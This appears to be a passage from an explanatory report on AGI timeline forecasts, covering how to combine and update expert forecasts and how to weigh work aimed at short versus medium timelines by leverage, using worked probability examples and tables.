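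Todd's rule for company leaders is no more precise over longer periods. Developments they said were six months away took up to three times that long. If their AGI predictions slipped by as much, Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of "two to three years" could mean any time from 2028 to 2035.

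## How to weigh short against medium forecasts

How much a timeline should guide action depends on more than its probability. Someone who sees only a 15% chance of AGI arriving before 2029 can still have good reason to spend nearly half of their effort on that scenario, if the work would do much more good than work aimed at later timelines.

### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and that forecasts should reflect this. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, he recommends "broad timelines", which spread probability over several decades. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

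Ord argues mainly from disagreement among experts. Well-informed people from different fields give dates decades apart, and no single person can judge all of their evidence. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to believe that nearly everyone outside it is wrong. But when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect to be wrong about half the time. Ord concludes that each should take the other's dates seriously.

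Many of these experts are also very uncertain about their own forecasts. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped a lot. Epoch AI collected other leading forecasts that year, and every 80% interval among them was at least 50 years wide.

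In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord explains why AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Repeated trial and error works for mathematics and coding, but an AI learning to run a café that way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Even a superintelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and Ord thinks it could need between six months and 20 years to gain the experience for senior roles, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling what they learn. Ord also couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

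Disagreement is a weaker reason for broad timelines if some of the people who disagree have better evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, whose median for fully automated AI research is March 2031, says that allowing for other experts' opinions makes his distribution slightly wider and his median later. It also raises the probability he gives to very early dates, but he doesn't think the overall change matters much. It is hard to tell from people's records who the better judges are, since those who forecast benchmarks well may still be wrong about AGI.

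Two broad distributions can also disagree about the next few years. As Ord presented Kokotajlo's distribution in March, AI that equals top human experts had a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The chance was 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Ord gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by March 2029. The two milestones differ somewhat, but a government would prepare differently for a 28% chance than for a 10% one. Accepting Ord's argument therefore doesn't settle how much probability to put on the early dates.

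### Mixing forecasts

Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than combine the three distributions from 2023. The usual way to do this is to give each forecast a weight for how likely it is to be right, and then average the probabilities:

combined chance = *w*₁ × *P*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ + …

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and each *P* is one forecast's probability for the same event by the same date. It is a mistake to average the dates instead. The average of 2028 and 2045 is about 2036, which neither forecaster may consider likely.

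In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Suppose a reader combines the midpoint of this range, 50%, with a medium forecast that gives the same event a 1% chance.

| Weight on the short forecast | Combined chance before 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 40% |

A reader who thinks the short forecast is probably wrong, and gives it a weight of only 20%, still ends up with a combined chance of 11%. To bring that down to 2%, they would have to be 98% sure that the short forecast was wrong. This is why Ord's argument matters in practice for people who favour medium timelines. People who favour short timelines face the same problem with later dates, because even a modest weight on a medium forecast leaves a substantial chance that AGI takes decades.

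The weights should change as events test the forecasts. If 2027 ends without AGI, someone who had given the two forecasts equal weight should lower the short one from 50% to 34%, because that outcome had a 50% chance under the short forecast and a 99% chance under the medium one. A single year without AGI is therefore real evidence against a short forecast, but not enough to justify dropping it.

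### How far one report should move a forecast

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if one view were true than if the other were. The following example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, treats "short" and "medium" as the only possibilities.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability on short timelines and 70% on medium ones. They think AI progress had a 20% chance of accelerating strongly by now if timelines are short, and a 2% chance if they are medium. They then learn that it has accelerated strongly. The chance of short timelines and strong acceleration was 30% × 20%, or 6%, and the chance of medium timelines and strong acceleration was 70% × 2%, or 1.4%. Short timelines account for 6 of these 7.4 percentage points, so their probability rises to 81%.

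But people usually learn about acceleration from a report, and a report can be wrong. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for instance, may overstate the acceleration. Suppose that there was a 15% chance of such a report appearing even if no real acceleration had happened, and that a real one would certainly have led to a report. The chance of seeing the report is then

- 20% + 0.8 × 15% = 32% if timelines are short
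- 2% + 0.98 × 15% = 16.7% if timelines are medium.

In the first calculation, the report was ten times as likely under short timelines as under medium ones. It is now only about twice as likely, so the probability of short timelines rises from 30% to 45% instead of 81%.

| Chance of such a report without real acceleration | Probability of short timelines after the report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 2% | 70% |
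| 5% | 60% |
| 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 38% |

Even a small risk of a mistaken report makes a large difference, because real acceleration is so unlikely on medium timelines. With a 2% risk of error, about half of the reports of acceleration would be mistaken if medium timelines are right.

Given the 15% risk, the person should put the chance that the acceleration is real at only 35% after reading the report. The probability of short timelines would rise to 81% if outsiders then confirmed the acceleration, and fall to 26% if they showed that it hadn't happened. Checking the report would therefore be much more useful than asking another forecaster to interpret it. A similar assessment at a second company would be especially useful because it would use different data.

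People who start far apart will stay far apart after reading a report like this. With the same 15% risk, someone who started at 5% would end at 9%, and someone who started at 60% would end at 74%.

The result also depends on what a medium forecast predicts. Real acceleration is strong evidence against Erdil's view but weaker evidence against Arvind Narayanan's, because slow adoption elsewhere is compatible with faster research inside AI companies. If strong acceleration had a 10% chance under medium timelines instead of 2%, even a perfectly reliable report would raise the probability of short timelines only to 46%.

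### Forecasters who share data

Someone who hears the same conclusion from several forecasters may count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose three analyses each seem three times as likely to appear if timelines are short. If they are independent, the factors multiply to 27 and raise a 30% probability of short timelines to 92%. If all three only restate one dataset, the correct factor is 3, and the probability rises to 56%.

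Forecasts of AGI share a lot of data. For example, *METR Time Horizons* gets a median of about three years to AGI from the same task-length measurements that the AI Futures Project uses, so an error in those measurements would shift both forecasts in the same direction.

Forecasters also copy one another. The newsletter Multiplier builds its calculations on Greenblatt's dates because its author mostly defers to him, so treating the two as independent forecasts would count Greenblatt twice. Agreement would show very little if all forecasters first adjusted towards one another, so Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to those he would hold without deferring to anyone.

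There is a standard formula for how much a group's average gains from each extra member. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones, and so are a hundred. With a correlation of 0.3, ten are worth 2.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and it can't be measured until AGI arrives. But the formula explains why a forecast based on different data, such as revenue or success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks, can add more than dozens of further opinions about METR's chart.

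This also limits Ord's argument from disagreement. If many experts on one side rely on the same evidence, their number shouldn't add much weight to that side. Weighting the lines of evidence is better than counting experts.

### Whether effort does more good on short timelines

To decide what to do, people need to know both how probable each timeline is and how much good their work would do on it, which specialists call leverage. A plan's expected value is each timeline's probability multiplied by the good the plan would do on that timeline, summed over all timelines.

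People who want to reduce the risks of AI often assume that their work will make the most difference if timelines are short. Few other people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is also probably more likely if AI arrives suddenly in an unprepared world, so there is more risk to reduce.

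William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this assumption in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people who work on these risks can recruit and train others, invest their money and understand the problem better. They note that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make its resources two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would probably also do more by then, so each extra dollar or researcher might achieve less.

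Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then seize all the power or a war ruins civilisation. So the value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

MacAskill and Taylor estimated the second factor by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters. The table shows Taylor's guesses. Each assumes that there has been no takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

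| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Those people reasoning and bargaining well enough to act on their values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

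The estimates are most favourable in the 2035 column. An early and sudden arrival of powerful AI makes a seizure of power more likely, and a late one makes it more likely that China, which they think would concentrate power more, leads the technology. (They give 14% for all four in 2045, but Taylor's own numbers multiply to 16%.) MacAskill's guesses are much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but are also highest for 2035.

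Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world by Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world therefore does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. For someone who thinks the 2027 world is half as likely as the 2035 world, the equivalent reduction in the 2027 world is about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

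These ratios are small compared with their uncertainty. MacAskill and Taylor describe many of their inputs as guesses, and say that if they repeated the exercise on another day, they might find that the future looks best on the shortest timeline. Even so, leverage depends on more than how neglected or dangerous a timeline is.

MacAskill and Taylor reach different conclusions for different kinds of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well reduce takeover risk enough on short timelines to justify focusing on those timelines. Funders probably have more leverage on timelines of around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they may also be able to pay for AI systems that do research, which are much easier to hire in large numbers than people. Work that tries to improve the future in other ways,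 such as by preventing coups, matters only if humans avoid a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think this is more likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively recommend that people doing such work focus on timelines of about 2045.

They wrote in January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. About 13 months now remain, so fewer new projects could finish in time. For most people, the leverage of that scenario has therefore probably fallen, even if its probability has risen.

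### Multiplying importance by leverage

The newsletter Multiplier applies this kind of reasoning numerically. It argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, since some will come before AGI and others years after it. It reports that Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution of these decisions, with 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The distribution falls later than his forecast of automated research, because people would still have to decide how to use the technology.

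The author then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage: 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and 1/3 for the years after 2036. The results are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The years before 2029 go from 15% of the importance to 44%, the largest share.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends mostly on the multipliers. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author accepts that they could be totally wrong. The next table applies other multipliers to the same starting shares.

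| Multipliers (before 2029, 2029–2036, after 2036) | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (Multiplier's choice) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1, 1.5, 1 | 12% | 31% | 24% | 33% |
| 1/2, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

The fifth row follows the pattern MacAskill and Taylor found for the value of the future, with the middle years somewhat ahead. The last row might suit someone who works on the long-term shape of society and thinks this work does more good with more time. These people could agree on every probability and still put from 6% to 59% of their effort into preparing for the years before 2029.

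The starting shares matter too. If the share before 2029 were 5% instead of 15%, and the other ten percentage points moved to the years after 2036, Multiplier's own multipliers would give the early years 20% instead of 44%.

Multiplier applies the method to a choice many young people face. Someone could take a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027, which would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. Without the degree, they would work throughout the first three periods, which together have 60% of the importance. With it, they would miss the first period but be 1.4 times as effective in the other two, which gives 1.4 × 45%, or 63%, so the degree is slightly better. Adjusting for leverage changes the totals to 87% without the degree and 61% with it, so starting work immediately is better.

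This decision is very sensitive to leverage. With the other multipliers fixed, the degree stops being worthwhile once the first period's multiplier exceeds 1.2. Someone unsure whether early work is 10% or 50% more valuable than later work can't use the calculation to choose. They would do better to consider how much they would learn and whether they could return to the degree later.

### Which part of the distribution to aim at

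Oscar Delaney suggests a simpler rule in *What timelines to act on*. He thinks the reasons for focusing on earlier dates are slightly stronger than those for later ones, and suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is about March 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast of automated research, and probably around 2033 on Ord's forecast of transformative AI. The rule is a shortcut, since Delaney accepts that people should ideally consider every timeline in proportion to its likelihood and their impact on it.

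One of his considerations depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of AGI before 2030, and that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes that early and a 5% chance if it comes later. The total probability of catastrophe is then 7.5% from early AGI and 3.75% from later AGI. Two thirds of the danger comes from AGI arriving before 2030, so someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on that case.

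Now suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 95% if AGI comes early and 60% if it comes late. The probability that AGI comes early and the world survives is then just over 1%, while the probability that it comes late and the world survives is 30%. Nearly all the chance of survival is in the later years, so it may be better to prepare for those. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore have the same timeline and sensibly plan for different parts of it. The pessimist's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, though, because it depends on how much their work would change the odds, and a very dangerous early period might still offer good opportunities to do that.

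Delaney also points out that switching from short-term to long-term work is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for AGI by 2029 still has time to make a new plan if it doesn't arrive, but someone who plans for 2045 can't recover the lost years if it arrives in 2028.

### Whether short-term work also helps later

In a related reply to Ord, Greenblatt says he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful and do little harm if AGI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AGI comes soon. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models might need only modest changes to work in 2032, but a new university department whose first students graduate in 2032 would not help in 2028. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since researchers who prepare for short timelines could later move to other problems, but they add that some long-term work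 has to start now.

Plans made for short timelines transfer worst to longer ones when they have harmful long-term effects. Ord's example is the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. They might preserve an American lead for several years, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response. He also worries that people who expect AGI within two years will compromise their principles to please whoever currently runs the government or the leading AI companies. If AGI takes ten years, those leaders may no longer be in charge, and the compromises and failed warnings could damage the reputations of those who made them. Greenblatt's reply seems right for most technical research but weaker for politics and public statements.

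Projects that take years to have an effect also lose less value than people often assume. Ord once thought AGI might be too close for him to write another book, which would need about five years to have much influence. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. With a 50% chance, it would keep half. In his July interview, Ord used the same range of losses, 20 to 50%, and argued that a project with ten times the impact of the alternatives easily makes up for them.

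Higher leverage on short timelines makes the test harder to pass, but not impossible. For example, immediate work might do three units of good if AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later, while a five-year project would do no good if AI arrives before it is finished.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value of immediate work | How many units of good the five-year project must do if it finishes in time |
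|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it grew to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. A project that grows like that could pass either test, but an ordinary research paper that took five years probably couldn't.

The exact probability that AI arrives first matters much more for longer projects. A 20-year project keeps 60% of its expected value if that probability is 40%, but only 10% if it is 90%. If two funders both describe AGI as "likely within 20 years", one could still value the same project six times as highly as the other.

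### Different people can prepare for different dates

Many kinds of work have diminishing returns. The first ten people who prepare a plan for AGI in 2028 will probably achieve more than the next ten, so it makes sense for a society to spread its effort across periods even if one has the highest leverage. If each doubling of effort on a period adds the same amount of progress on that period, the best division of effort matches the weighted shares, such as Multiplier's 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. If returns didn't diminish at all, everyone should work on whichever period gave the most good per hour.

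An individual doesn't have to divide their own time this way. Ord compares the problem to a volcano that experts think could erupt within a year or not for more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later. Different people can do the two jobs, as long as both get done. He thinks a minister who hears that experts are uncertain must prepare for all the dates they find credible rather than choose the most convenient one.

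Delaney and MacAskill and Taylor suggest which kinds of work fit which dates.

| Work | Timelines on which it is most useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Very short | It can take effect before laws do |
| Detailed plans based on existing safety techniques | Short | There would be no time to develop better ones |
| American government policy | Almost all | The government matters whenever AI arrives |
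| AI safety research in China | Medium | It takes years to build, and China is more likely to lead by then |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Medium | They need time to reach influential positions |

Career stage also matters. Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI companies and senior officials should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Benjamin Todd makes a similar point in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone has to bet on the earliest. A senior official can influence a decision next month, but a new graduate may have little influence for several years, so early timelines offer them fewer opportunities. Todd also thinks, however,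 that many people could move into useful jobs within months.

No one has a good count of how people currently divide their effort. Ord believes that governments pay far too little attention to the possibility that AI will transform the world soon. He suspects, though he isn't sure, that AI safety specialists have the opposite problem and neglect work that takes five years or more. Multiplier suggests that the field's division of effort may already be close to the weighted shares. A survey of what organisations and funders are working on, and when they expect it to pay off, would help settle this disagreement without requiring agreement on a date for AGI.
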